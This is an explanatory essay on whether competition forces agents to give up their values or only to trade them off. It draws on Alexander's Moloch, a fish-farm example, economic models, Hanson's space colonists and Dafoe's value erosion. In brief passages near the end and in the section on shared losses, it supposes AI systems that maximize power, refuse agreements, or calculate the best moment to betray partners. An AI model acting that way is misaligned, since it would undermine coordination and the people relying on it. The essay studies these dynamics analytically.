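# Whether competition forces agents to give up their other values or only to trade them off

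## The question and the terms it needs

Firms, states, animals and people can often compete better by giving up something else they care about. A company can drop a safety check, and a country can move money from its schools to its army. Economists, biologists, philosophers and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked how far this goes. Some hold that hard enough competition eventually removes every value that puts an agent at a disadvantage. Others think rivals give up a little of one thing for a little of another, and then stop. A value here is anything an agent cares about for its own sake, such as leisure, fairness, safety or art. An agent is whoever or whatever competes. Competitiveness is an agent's ability to survive, grow or win against rivals in a given contest.

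### A lake with a thousand fish farms

*The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, gives a much-repeated example. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all thousand pollute, none earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

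Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others copy him. By the time four hundred farms have switched off their filters, Steve makes $600, which is less than he made when everybody filtered, and the farms that still filter make $300. So he talks his neighbours into a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who now makes $999, and farmers start switching off their filters again.

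Steve makes more money by skipping the filter, whatever his neighbours do. If *m* of the other farms pollute, running the filter leaves him with 700 − *m* dollars a month and skipping it leaves him with 999 − *m*, which is $299 more for any *m*. Game theorists call skipping the filter a dominant strategy because it is the best reply to anything the others might do. When every farm skips it, they all earn nothing, yet a farmer who turned his filter back on alone would lose $299 a month. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own.

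That definition doesn't require the outcome to be good. *Moloch*, a wiki entry by Ruby and Ravid on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the general trap as a bad Nash equilibrium. In its example, scientists each spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with the rest. They all lose that time, and the total amount of grant money stays the same.

A Nash equilibrium can also exist where nobody has a dominant strategy, and such traps are easier to leave. Alexander imagined a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rule. Each person obeys because the others do. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply from another blog, points out that the system would collapse once someone says over dinner that it is nonsense, the family agrees not to kill anyone over it, and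 the agreement spreads from household to household. Talk works there because people want to stop as soon as they trust the others to stop, whereas on the lake a farmer still gains $299 by defecting, even if he trusts the others.

Nintil also suggests that Alexander's pessimism depends on people being 100% selfish, and that even 95% selfishness would change the picture. In the lake example, one farm's filter saves the other 999 farms $1 each. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own would value that benefit at about $50. Running the filter costs him $299, so he would still turn it off. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents to keep it on. That is much more concern for others than Nintil suggests is needed, though far less than valuing their money as much as his own. The threshold would be lower if each farm's waste did more damage.

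### Alexander's claim and its condition

The fish farmers lose only money, but Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the same reasoning to everything else that people care about. He took the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for a system that everyone inside it hates but keeps going.

In his argument, rivals compete for some X, such as profit, votes, territory or offspring. At some point one of them sees a way to get more X by giving up something else it values. Rivals who take the opportunity prosper, and those who refuse it die out. Once all the survivors have taken it, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but each of them is worse off and the value is gone. The process repeats with each new opportunity until there is nothing left to trade away.

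Alexander attaches a condition to that statement, which quoted alone sounds like a prediction that everything of value will disappear. He gives fourteen cases, and he calls the competition intense enough to push everyone towards bare subsistence in only ten of them. One of the ten is a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but cannot, because a cheaper rival would take his customers. Another is a population of rats on a crowded island. The other four cases, which include American colleges, scientific publishing and Congress, are milder. People there follow their incentives and waste a great deal, but nobody has to give up everything to keep competing.

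Alexander never quantifies how intense competition must be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), reads the condition as perfect competition in the economist's sense: many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. In such a market the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, so a manufacturer who spends anything on a goal that customers don't pay for sells at a loss. Nintil notes that the manufacturer's helplessness then follows from the definition, and that no such market exists. Both points seem right, which leaves the factual question of how much slack real rivals have, meaning resources they can spend on other values and still survive.

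Alexander himself asks why the world has not already sunk to subsistence, and he names four restraints.

Spare resources are the simplest check on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they don't need to fight over it. Alexander thinks that people today live in a similar period of plenty, and that it leaves room for art, philosophy and love. Such a period ends when the population grows until there is no longer food to spare.

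Physical limits also restrict how far competition can push agents to sacrifice their other values. A slaveholder who denied his slaves food and sleep would get less work out of them, so even a purely greedy one has a reason to let them eat and rest. A sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each pregnancy.

Other competitions reward what people want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take, however strong its rivals are. Alexander considers this restraint valuable and fragile. If the owners find a pesticide that raises the yield and makes drinkers ill without their knowing why, the market stops protecting the drinkers. If five workers turn up for each job, it stops protecting the workers, and if a robot can pick the beans, the plantation no longer needs workers at all. The market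 never protected a rare bird that nests on the plantation, unless customers or workers cared about it.

The last restraint is coordination, which means an agreement plus some way to enforce it. On the lake, Steve could declare himself king and threaten anyone who unplugs their filter, which would raise every farm's income from zero to $700. Other examples range from governments to students who shun cheats. Alexander expects technology to weaken the other three restraints, because it will create new ways to trade values for advantage. So his long-run hope is coordination, though he doubts that people will manage enough of it.

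In *Earth: A Status Report*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Alexander has neither empirical nor theoretical proof that competition will take everything. He is right, because Alexander's essay describes a mechanism and gives examples, which can't show how often the mechanism runs to completion. Mowshowitz goes through the same cases and finds most of them mild in practice: poison does not keep turning up in coffee, most families spend reasonable sums on housing, and most countries hold their military budgets to a modest share of the economy. His list is as informal as Alexander's, and a defender of the claim could answer that it only describes a temporary surplus that competition has not yet used up. Mowshowitz partly concedes this, accepting that ordinary resistance would not hold against a superhuman AI or anything else that pursued a single goal with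 comparable force.

### Corners and interiors

Economists can precisely describe the difference between giving something up entirely and giving up some of it. Suppose a bakery owner has $5,000 a month to divide between advertising and shorter hours for her staff, and she values the shorter hours for their own sake. The table shows what each successive $1,000 is worth to her, in points on her own scale.

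| | Advertising | Shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 |

Her best choice is to spend $3,000 on advertising and $2,000 on hours, which earns 36 points. Putting everything into advertising would earn only 30. A best choice that gives something to each use is called an interior solution, and it corresponds formally to a trade-off. A best choice that puts everything into one use is called a corner solution, and it corresponds to total sacrifice.

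Suppose a rival opens across the street, so that advertising matters twice as much and every number in its column doubles. She moves to $4,000 on advertising and $1,000 on hours. Her staff are worse off, but she is still at an interior solution. She goes to the corner only when the advertising numbers have roughly quadrupled, because the fifth $1,000 on advertising is then worth 8 points and the first $1,000 on hours is worth only 7. In general, she gives up a value completely when the last dollar spent on competing is worth more to her than the first dollar spent on the value. If the gains never tapered off, a tiny advantage would be enough. At a steady 6 points per $1,000 for advertising and 5 for hours, she would spend nothing on hours.

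She can also reach the corner by a route unrelated to her scale. Suppose that any bakery spending less than $4,000 on advertising loses its customers and closes. She then has $1,000 of slack to use as she likes. If the threshold rises to $5,000, she has no slack and must drop the shorter hours or close the shop, however much she cares about her staff. Alexander's argument relies mainly on this second route, so evidence that people value many things does not refute it, though evidence about thresholds might.

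### Changed conduct and changed populations

Adaptation means that agents change their own conduct because rivals press them. A bakery owner adapts if she gives up her staff's shorter hours because the shop across the street has done so. Selection means that some agents grow and others disappear, so the population changes even if no single agent does. If the owner instead keeps the shorter hours and goes bankrupt, and a chain that requires longer hours takes over the premises, the street's bakeries have become harsher employers through selection.

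Alexander tends to treat the two processes as one, as when he writes that competitors must sacrifice a value or lose out to others who will. Both can produce the same street of bakeries, but they lead to different outcomes when competition eases. The owner who adapted still cares about her staff and will restore their hours when she can afford to, whereas selection may have left no owners who want to do so.

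They also differ in foresight. Evolution, as Nintil stresses, works by blind trial and error on whatever already exists, whereas people in firms can copy each other, see a shortage coming and prepare for it. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* describes an imaginary planet where an eye needs three separate parts, which are useless until all three are present, and each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. An animal with the whole eye would outcompete everything around it. But an animal with one part is slightly worse off than neighbours with none, so under strict selection its line dies out before the second part can arise. The eye can evolve only where selection is weak. A company that understood the plan could borrow money to pay for the first two parts and profit once it had the third.

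But foresight does not always protect other values. Steve could see where the unplugging would lead, and it was still in his interest to unplug. Owners who look ahead may also find a profitable sacrifice sooner than they would through blind variation.

### Shared losses and favoured values

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a further distinction that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* blurs. Some competition leaves every rival worse off than they would be under an available alternative. Two countries that build up large arsenals against each other would both prefer smaller ones and more money for other things. The fish farms are another example, since all thousand owners would rather have $700 than nothing. In such cases an agreement could in principle solve the problem, because no one benefits from the waste itself, though the agreement may be very hard to reach and enforce.

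Other competition favours some values over others, and then the winning side may have nothing to gain from an agreement. Carlsmith's main example is an agent that wants growth or power for its own sake and has no other use for resources. He called such agents "locusts", but came to regret the word and suggested "power maximizer" instead. Suppose that two civilisations are racing to settle the galaxies, and that burning up a whole galaxy lets a civilisation travel 1% faster to the next one. Rivals who want to use the galaxies for something, even something as pointless as making paperclips, all have a reason to agree to stop the burning. A power maximizer has no such reason, because it wants to expand quickly for its own sake.

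The same asymmetry can arise in more ordinary ways. One side may refuse to lie or steal, or may have fragile human beings to protect, while its rival has no such constraint. In the lake example, the rival would be like a company that wanted the other 999 to go bankrupt and could live on its savings until they did, so it would have no reason to join a pact to use filters.

Carlsmith's answer for such cases is to prevent the kind of agent that competition favours from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. He finds this frightening too, since a power strong enough to do it could become tyrannical or halt all growth and experiment. It is uncertain how often the problem arises. An agent with gentler values can sometimes copy the most competitive strategy now and serve those values later. This is known as strategy-stealing, and where it works, the power-maximiser's advantage shrinks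 or disappears.

This leaves three positions. On the total-sacrifice view, hard competition drives agents to the corner, by adaptation or by selection, and they eventually lose every value that puts them at any competitive disadvantage. On the trade-off view, interior solutions last because most rivals keep some slack and because each further dollar or hour spent on competing tends to bring in less than the last. On the postponement view, a value that can wait may survive even a ruthless contest if its holders win or hold their own and still care about it afterwards, but one that needs serving every day, such as the safety of people alive now, may not. The three views differ on how much slack real contests leave, whether that slack shrinks over time, how quickly the returns to competing diminish, and whether an agent that sets a value aside to compete will ever pick it up again.

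## The case that competition removes every value that costs something

The argument that competition forces agents to give up their other values rests mostly on compound growth. Its proponents assume that agents care about different things and pass their habits on to children, copies or successors. Keeping a value takes money, time or effort that an agent could have spent on growing. Because growth compounds, agents without the value pull further ahead every year. Proponents also assume that nobody can leave the competition or enforce an agreement to protect the value. The agents who keep it therefore become an ever smaller part of the population, and the same process then repeats with the next value that takes resources to keep.

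Adaptation can speed up this selection. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, described both processes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said that a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which either copy it or lose their resources to it.

### How fast a costly value loses ground

Two hypothetical groups of herders start with equal herds. The first group puts its whole surplus into more animals, so its herd grows at a rate *g*. The second spends a fraction *c* of its surplus on music, so its herd grows at *g*(1 − *c*). After *t* years, the first herd has multiplied by exp(*gt*) and the second by exp(*g*(1 − *c*)*t*). The ratio of the second herd to the first is then exp(−*gct*), which halves every ln 2/(*gc*) ≈ 0.693/(*gc*) years.

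If music takes 10% of the surplus and growth is 3% a year, the musicians' herd halves relative to the other herd every 231 years. If growth is 100% a year, each halving takes about 7 years. The formula assumes continuous compounding, so a rate of 100% multiplies a population by about 2.7 each year. No herd grows that fast, but the number of copies of a computer program might.

| Share of surplus spent on the value | Halving time at 3% growth | Halving time at 100% growth | How much the faster group grows in that time |
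|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,310 years | 69 years | about 10³⁰-fold |
| 10% | 231 years | 7 years | 1,024-fold |
| 50% | 46 years | 1.4 years | 4-fold |

The last column holds for either growth rate because a value's losses depend on the faster group's total growth, however long that growth took.

The musicians may not mind their shrinking share, because their own herd grows 512-fold in the time it takes the other herd to become twice as large as theirs. They have a reason to worry about their share only if both groups need something in fixed supply. If the valley can feed only 1,000 animals and overcrowding kills the same proportion of each herd, the ratio of their herd to the other still halves every 231 years. But now the musicians' herd also shrinks in absolute numbers, and after ten halvings they have about one animal left.

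Something like this may have happened to most of the world's hunter-gatherers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi recounts that farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with foragers over territory, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more often ill. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. On some remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, foragers kept their way of life because farmers did not yet have the ships to reach them. Their share of the world's population fell, as other foragers' did, but for a long time this made no difference to them.

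The table also shows a problem with the claim that competition removes *every* value that slows growth. For a value that slows growth by 1%, one halving requires the faster group to grow about 10³⁰-fold, and a single sheep multiplied that many times would outweigh the Sun. Growth alone cannot remove values with such small effects, because the universe would run out of material first. The argument needs a population in which deaths keep making room for births, so that selection can continue indefinitely without the population getting bigger.

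### Hanson's colonists

Hanson (1998) built a model with that feature in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists spread from star to star. Each colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star with usable resources, and then launches craft called seeds towards other oases. Most seeds die on the way, and the first to land at an empty oasis owns it. Colonists choose how long to wait before launching, how far and fast to send their seeds, and how tough to make them.

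Hanson asks which colonists end up at the outer edge. If the colonies there could more than replace themselves, some could launch a little sooner or fly a little further and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form a new edge. This continues until the colonists at the edge are moving as fast as they can while still replacing themselves. At that speed, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony.

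In Hanson's notation, the number of seeds that a colony delivers is *G* = *R*/(*CA*), where *R* is the resources the colony can spend on seeds, *C* is the resources each seed requires, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to arrive. At the edge, *G* equals 1. The equation has no term for art or leisure, but spending on them leaves less for seeds. A lineage that flew at the same speed and spent a tenth of *R* on something else would have a *G* of 0.9, and its numbers at the edge would halve about every seven generations. If it spent 1%, they would halve about every 69 generations. The lineage could fly more slowly instead, but it would then fall behind the edge. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson adds that colonists who linger too long or choose not to replicate also end up outnumbered.

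He acknowledges that the result requires colonists' values to vary or be able to change, colonies to be free to act on them, and the expansion to have lasted long enough for selection to settle who leads it. He calls these "not the only reasonable assumptions". He also assumes that nobody enforces ownership of empty oases, arguing that it is hard to see how anyone could police seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. As evidence that selection is powerful, he cites earlier simulations of interstellar colonisation in which its effects appeared even over fairly small distances.

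But the model describes the world after selection has finished. Hanson gives every colony the same preferences and works out what they must be, so he does not estimate how long other values would take to disappear. That depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists make many short hops and so pass through many generations. Settlers who crossed long distances in one go would pass through few, and competition might then lead them to different strategies. A lineage that gave up a tenth of its seeds in each generation would, after three generations, still have 73% of the numbers it would otherwise have had.

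Hanson's colonists also skip oases that support only slow growth, and his model allows large quiet regions full of unused resources. People content to grow slowly might live there happily. Hanson expects the few stragglers to hurry to catch up, but that is because he gives them the same preferences as everyone else.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, had expected selection to work the other way. They argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, leaving the peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. They accepted that this peacefulness would have to extend, very precisely, to every state and every individual. That would be hard for colonies light years apart to achieve, and one surviving fast lineage is enough to produce Hanson's edge. Hanson (2008) doesn't treat the outcome as fixed, however, and wrote that the mix of personalities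 among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Limits that technology may remove

Faster-growing competitors could also appear much closer to us. Alexander expected technology to weaken the physical limits that hold competition back. Sotala (2012) had already built an argument on this point in *Technology will destroy human nature*, starting from an experiment with a virus.

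In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and let them copy themselves again. A virus normally has to make a protein coat, but here it did not need one. The strands that copied fastest took over. By Sotala's account, 74 generations cut the genome from 4,500 bases to 220, and the result became known as Spiegelman's monster.

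Sotala thinks people could lose some of their traits the way fish in dark caves lose their sight, because eyes use energy and no longer help. In his view, storytelling, friendship and having a separate mind have been a net advantage only because of limits on what bodies and brains can do. People cannot merge their minds, rewrite their desires or make copies of the best workers. If technology removes those limits, the old traits will become a disadvantage, and anyone who keeps them will have to compete with rivals who have given them up.

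He takes his bleakest cases from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) asks why humour, love, sport and art should remain useful to those who have them. Suppose people could upload their minds to computers and copy them. The minds best at getting and keeping hardware to run on would multiply most. Bostrom suggests that the winning way of life might then be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". In another scenario, people outsource their arithmetic, then their use of language, then their personal decisions to outside programs, and remove the parts of their minds that did these jobs until no conscious experience remains. Copying would also make growth of 100% a year or more conceivable. At that speed, a value that uses 10% of its holders' resources each year would halve their position relative to competitors every seven years.

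Spiegelman's experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly remove what a replicator doesn't need. But he supplied everything the RNA used, and the genes it lost were useless only in his dish. The strands also kept 220 bases. Competition might remove friendship, as selection removed the genes for the coat, or keep it, as selection kept those bases. The experiment doesn't show which will happen, because that depends on what future competitors will have to do.

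Human history looks more encouraging for friendship. Sotala quotes a long list of things found in cultures around the world, including cooking, dance, hospitality, jokes and music. These have survived thousands of years of rivalry between societies. He answers that the old limits were still in place throughout. His answer is consistent, but it means that no amount of past survival could count against his view. As a remedy, Bostrom proposes a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could control evolution. Sotala doubts that it would work, but gives no particular reason.

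### Value erosion

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argued that intense competition gives decision-makers an incentive to sacrifice any human value that trades off against performance, a process he called value erosion. He began with developers who race to build advanced AI and cut corners on safety because safety slows them down. He suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies.

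Dafoe (2022) added an example from the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Rivalry between countries thus became a reason to accept less competition at home.

These examples show competition putting pressure on a value, not removing it. Dafoe writes only that competition *can* push people to make the sacrifice. The effect also depends on who benefits from the value. Carmakers advertise the kinds of safety that buyers will pay for, so competition can improve those, but it is more likely to erode the safety of people who aren't customers. Dafoe worries more that, in the long run, competition might spread companies, countries or AI systems that lock in bad values permanently.

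A common objection is that people have become richer and freer even as technology has advanced and states have competed hard. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously get better after earlier revolutions such as the start of farming. The gains came after the industrial revolution, and he thinks they may have come because machines made human labour more productive and knowledge economies needed educated, free workers. On this account, states became stronger by treating their people well, so *c* in the formula was zero or even negative for two centuries, and competition favoured good treatment. AI could change that if it replaces more human labour than it assists, and if governments come to need their citizens' support less.

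This reply may be the most useful form of the total-sacrifice argument, because it ties the prediction to how much human work is still worth, which can be measured. Dafoe also thinks a slow process may be easier to notice and manage than a sudden disaster, though because it is slow, too few people may pay attention in time.

### The dream time

Hanson had already argued, in the 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*, that people today live in an exceptional period, much like the time of plenty that Alexander described. Our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence and mostly behaved in ways that helped them survive and multiply, and he expects our distant descendants to do the same. Today, rich people have enough wealth to live long and happy lives while acting on false beliefs and on values that don't help them multiply. *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, in First Things, quotes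 his examples: huge sums spent on extra medicine that doesn't make people healthier and on education that doesn't make them more productive.

Assadi offers two reasons to think the cushion is temporary. One is that a fixed stock of resources can probably yield only so much wealth. If so, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could bring it back down to subsistence. Rich countries are currently having fewer children, which seems to count against this. Hanson answers that some subgroups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, grow much faster than their neighbours. A group that starts as one person in a thousand and grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else becomes half the population in about 345 years, provided its children keep to their parents' ways.

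The other reason is that new technology now arrives too quickly for selection to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage of it. If progress slows, selection will have time to do so. This seems to conflict with Sotala's fear of new technology, but both can be true. Rapid change creates new ways to give up values for advantage, and a long period of stability afterwards lets selection spread the ones that work.

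Assadi grants that costly practices can last. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, and some constitutions and religious customs have endured for centuries. But if a value reduces annual growth by a tenth, from 3% to 2.7%, its holders take 231 years to lose half their relative position. We would therefore expect them to stay comfortable for a few generations whether or not the total-sacrifice view is correct.

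### What the conclusion needs

People who hold this view concentrate on defending the premise that nobody will enforce an agreement. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can safely ignore its rivals. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, someone who gives each an even chance, given that the previous ones have failed, must accept at least a one-in-eight risk that it wins. But Assadi predicts only a future that almost nobody would have chosen. He leaves open how good or bad it would be, and it could still include some values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage.

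Strategies must also pass intact from one generation to the next. Digital copying makes this more plausible, since a copied mind starts with the values of the original. But copying could equally end selection. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age, could protect their goals with error correction, and might be reset if those goals drifted. A civilisation that relied on such systems to make its decisions and enforce its rules might keep its values indefinitely.

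The argument also assumes that no new agents take up the value, and its proponents do little to defend this assumption. Suppose that each year one in a thousand of the herders who care only about growth takes up music, bringing their animals with them, and that nobody moves the other way. If *m* is the yearly rate of conversion, the musicians' share of the animals settles at *m*/(*gc*). If herds grow at *g* = 3% a year and music reduces that growth by *c* = 10%, the share is a third. If three in a thousand convert each year, the musicians eventually own nearly all the animals. Conversion has less effect when growth is faster. At 100% growth a year, a conversion rate of one in a thousand keeps the musicians' share at only 1%. Hanson's argument depends on values changing, since that is how fast colonists first appear, but changeable values will also produce colonists who would rather stay put.

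Finally, the argument holds only if the cost never falls to zero or shrinks towards it too quickly. The cost of a library of fixed size, for example, becomes a smaller share of a community's surplus as the community grows. If a value costs its holders 10% of their surplus at first and that share halves every century, then at 3% annual growth their relative position levels off at about 65% of where it started. Strategy-stealing, where it works, would also cut the cost to almost nothing for as long as the contest lasts.

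## The case that competitors balance several goals

The total-sacrifice argument assumes that giving up a value brings an advantage. Proponents of the trade-off view answer that the gain is often very small, so even ruthless rivals have reason to stop before they have given up everything. Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, attributes the opposite belief to an instinct that an agent must make any sacrifice that makes it stronger, because somebody else will. He quotes a commenter's example of a king with five districts and twenty competent managers who trust each other. The king could keep four managers in each district, which is more than each needs, or send ten or fifteen of them to conquer more districts. The commenter thinks he has to send them, since an empire that did so would outcompete him.

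Mowshowitz replies that kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break. Local governments keep passing rules that businesses dislike, and few states seize most of their citizens' wealth. Even people living close to subsistence usually have some life outside work. Congress is the only one of Alexander's fourteen cases that he more or less gives up on, though he says he has imagined much worse ones. These examples are evidence against the view that competitors make a sacrifice as soon as somebody discovers it, but weaker evidence against a slow decline like that of the music-loving herders.

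### What firms have to balance

Alexander's clothing manufacturer can't raise wages because a cheaper rival would take his customers. Nintil objects that the manufacturer must also keep his workers and shareholders from leaving and respect other people's property, and calls this "constrained profit maximizing". A company that offers high pay for exhausting work attracts people who want that bargain, but as it grows it runs out of them, and then it must offer easier terms or stop growing. Either way, some jobs with shorter hours survive. The argument works only if workers can turn down a bad offer, which they can't easily do when five of them compete for each job.

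Nintil also discusses the common prediction that governments will strip away regulation to attract business. The studies it cites found no such race to the bottom in pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in laws that protect employees.

If people are 95% selfish, the other 5% seems to matter more for making rules than for a farmer deciding whether to run his own filter. Suppose all thousand fish farms are polluting, and one farmer could bring about an enforceable pact to filter. If he is purely selfish, the pact is worth $700 a month to him. If he values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it is worth about $35,700 a month, because the other 999 farmers would together gain $699,300. So a little unselfishness may be enough to get rules written even where it is far too little to make people behave well without them.

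Nintil proposes a contract that binds nobody until every farmer has signed it. A farmer who refuses to sign gains nothing, because the contract fails without him, and once it takes effect a court can fine anyone who disconnects his filter. One farmer could still demand money for his signature. If each of the others paid him $100 a month, he would earn $100,600 and they would earn $600 each. Nintil would leave the courts to decide whether he had any right to pollute. But a contract enforced by a court is a form of coordination, which is Alexander's own remedy, so the proposal doesn't show that competitors balance their goals without enforcement.

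### When to stop cutting

Without enforcement, the trade-off view rests on diminishing returns. An agent should stop cutting back on a value when the competitiveness it would gain from a further cut is worth less to it than what it would lose of that value. If the agent spends a share *x* of its resources on competing and the remaining share *y* = 1 − *x* on the value, with benefits *f*(*x*) and *u*(*y*), the best interior split is where *f*′(*x*) = *u*′(*y*). At that point, a little more spending on either would bring the same benefit.

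If *f*(*x*) = *w* ln *x* and *u*(*y*) = ln *y*, where *w* measures how much competing matters to the agent, the best *y* is 1/(1 + *w*). The value gets half of the resources when *w* = 1, a tenth when *w* = 9, and a hundredth when *w* = 99. Its share never reaches zero, because the slope of the logarithm grows without limit as *y* approaches zero, so at some point moving more resources to competing would lose the agent more than it gained.

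The bakery owner, by contrast, valued her first $1,000 of shorter hours at only 7 points, so enough pressure could make her drop them altogether. With diminishing returns, an agent gives up a value gradually, but whether it keeps any of that value depends on how much it minds losing the last of it. Even then, someone who can spare only one hour in a hundred for friends may not feel that friendship has survived. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) applied the same contrast between steady and diminishing returns to an agent unsure which goal is right. With steady returns, the agent does best to put all its effort into the most likely goal, whereas diminishing returns can give it a reason to spread its effort across several.

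The calculation describes agents who choose for themselves, but selection can still work against them. Agents with *w* = 99 put 99% of their resources into competing, and agents with *w* = 9 put in 90%. If all of that turns into growth, the agents with *w* = 9 fall further behind every year, just as the musicians did. A value can survive selection only if agents compete worse without it.

### "And" contests and "or" contests

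Armstrong had described such cases in *Moloch* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its name with the wiki entry. His example was an election in which parties can work on their appearance or on the substance of their policies. In an "or" contest, a good enough appearance can make up for a lack of substance. In an "and" contest, a party needs at least some of each, perhaps because different groups of voters demand different things.

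Suppose a party has ten units of effort to divide between appearance, *A*, and substance, *S*, and appearance carries four times the weight of substance. In the table, the "or" score adds the two (0.8*A* + 0.2*S*). The "and" score multiplies them (*A*^0.8 × *S*^0.2), so it is zero if either one is zero.

| Appearance | Substance | "Or" score | "And" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
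| 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A party does best with no substance in the "or" contest but with two units of it in the "and" contest, where a party with none loses to every other party in the table. Harder competition would push that party to add substance.

Commenting on Armstrong's post, Dagon objected that intense competition forces an agent to sacrifice its other values, because anything it spends on them makes it more likely to lose. Armstrong answered that if the best mix for a party is 80% fluff and 20% substance, competition will push parties towards that mix. Both can be right, because substance wins votes in Armstrong's example.

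Armstrong also thinks that information can prevent some sacrifices, and he expects technological progress to make more of it available. If customers or journalists found out about the pesticide in Alexander's coffee example, the growers would suffer. But another commenter pointed out that the American food industry had lobbied for laws to stop activists from filming how farms treat their animals.

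A user called satt accepted that politics and shopping have limits of this kind, but doubted that humanity as a whole does, since a society organised ruthlessly for conquest could overrun one that also pursued other goals. Armstrong tentatively replied that ruthlessly efficient societies must also be highly coordinated, which might push them in other directions, though he did not specify which.

### Gains on both sides, then a choice

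Competition can even give people more of another value, such as leisure, if they start from a wasteful arrangement. Suppose a carpenter makes 80 chairs a month when she works 40 hours a week, 95 when she works 50 and 100 when she works 60. At 70 hours she makes only 97, because she is so tired that she spoils some of the wood. A workshop that cuts its week from 70 hours to 60 gets more chairs, and its carpenters get more leisure. If it cuts the week further, more leisure means fewer chairs. At 60 hours, then, the workshop has reached what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which having more of one thing means having less of another.

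The workshop's next move depends on its rivals and its carpenters' other options, as well as the frontier. If its rivals care only about selling chairs, competition will keep its working week at 60 hours. If its carpenters can easily find other jobs, it may have to offer them a 50-hour week. Even if only chairs count, competition won't push the week past 60 hours, which leaves each carpenter 108 hours for sleep and everything else.

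Technology can shift that point either way. A better saw might let her make 100 chairs in 50 hours, while a drug that kept her alert might make 80 hours the most productive week. Alexander imagined a change of the second kind, with slaveholders giving their slaves the stimulant modafinil.

Real rivals sometimes keep making sacrifices after these stop helping them. Nintil quotes Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, on the company's fight with Elon Musk's X.com. Many people at PayPal worked 100-hour weeks. Thiel had no doubt that this was counterproductive, but they were thinking about beating X.com. In March 2000 the two companies agreed to merge because their founders had come to fear a financial crash more than each other.

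Mowshowitz suspects that much everyday sacrifice is equally useless. He thinks people usually give up their slack to be seen doing it, and almost never because it makes them more efficient, though he admits he has not yet justified the claim. If he is right, many of these people could stop working evenings without becoming less competitive, provided their bosses stopped rewarding exhaustion.

### Values that competition produced

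A bolder defence is that competition gave us our values. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that humans evolved under the kind of competition that Alexander fears. He argues that if competition could produce creatures like us, a model in which it destroys every value must be wrong somewhere.

Millidge argues that people who work together can beat people who fight alone, so selection favours traits that help groups hold together. Affection leads animals to help each other, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Envy, in his view, helps to stop any one member from becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest, and play and curiosity lead animals to explore. Societies build ideals such as justice, honour and duty on these drives and teach those ideals to each generation. He thinks liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth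 and nineteenth centuries partly because people with different beliefs could work together in them.

Millidge expects creatures with spare resources mostly to drift at random into strange habits that we would not value either. Alexander, by contrast, sees such slack as what leaves room for art and love.

Millidge thinks competition produces values like ours only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, be able to gain by trading, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and talk to each other. They must also find it hard to calculate when cheating would benefit them, so that they adopt a rule such as "do not steal" and keep to it. He lists several ways in which AI systems might not meet these conditions. One system could become far stronger than the others. Systems might merge instead of trading, or read each other's thoughts so well that none could cheat and none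 needed values that guard against cheating. They might also be clever enough to work out the best moment to betray a partner, and so not need a general rule.

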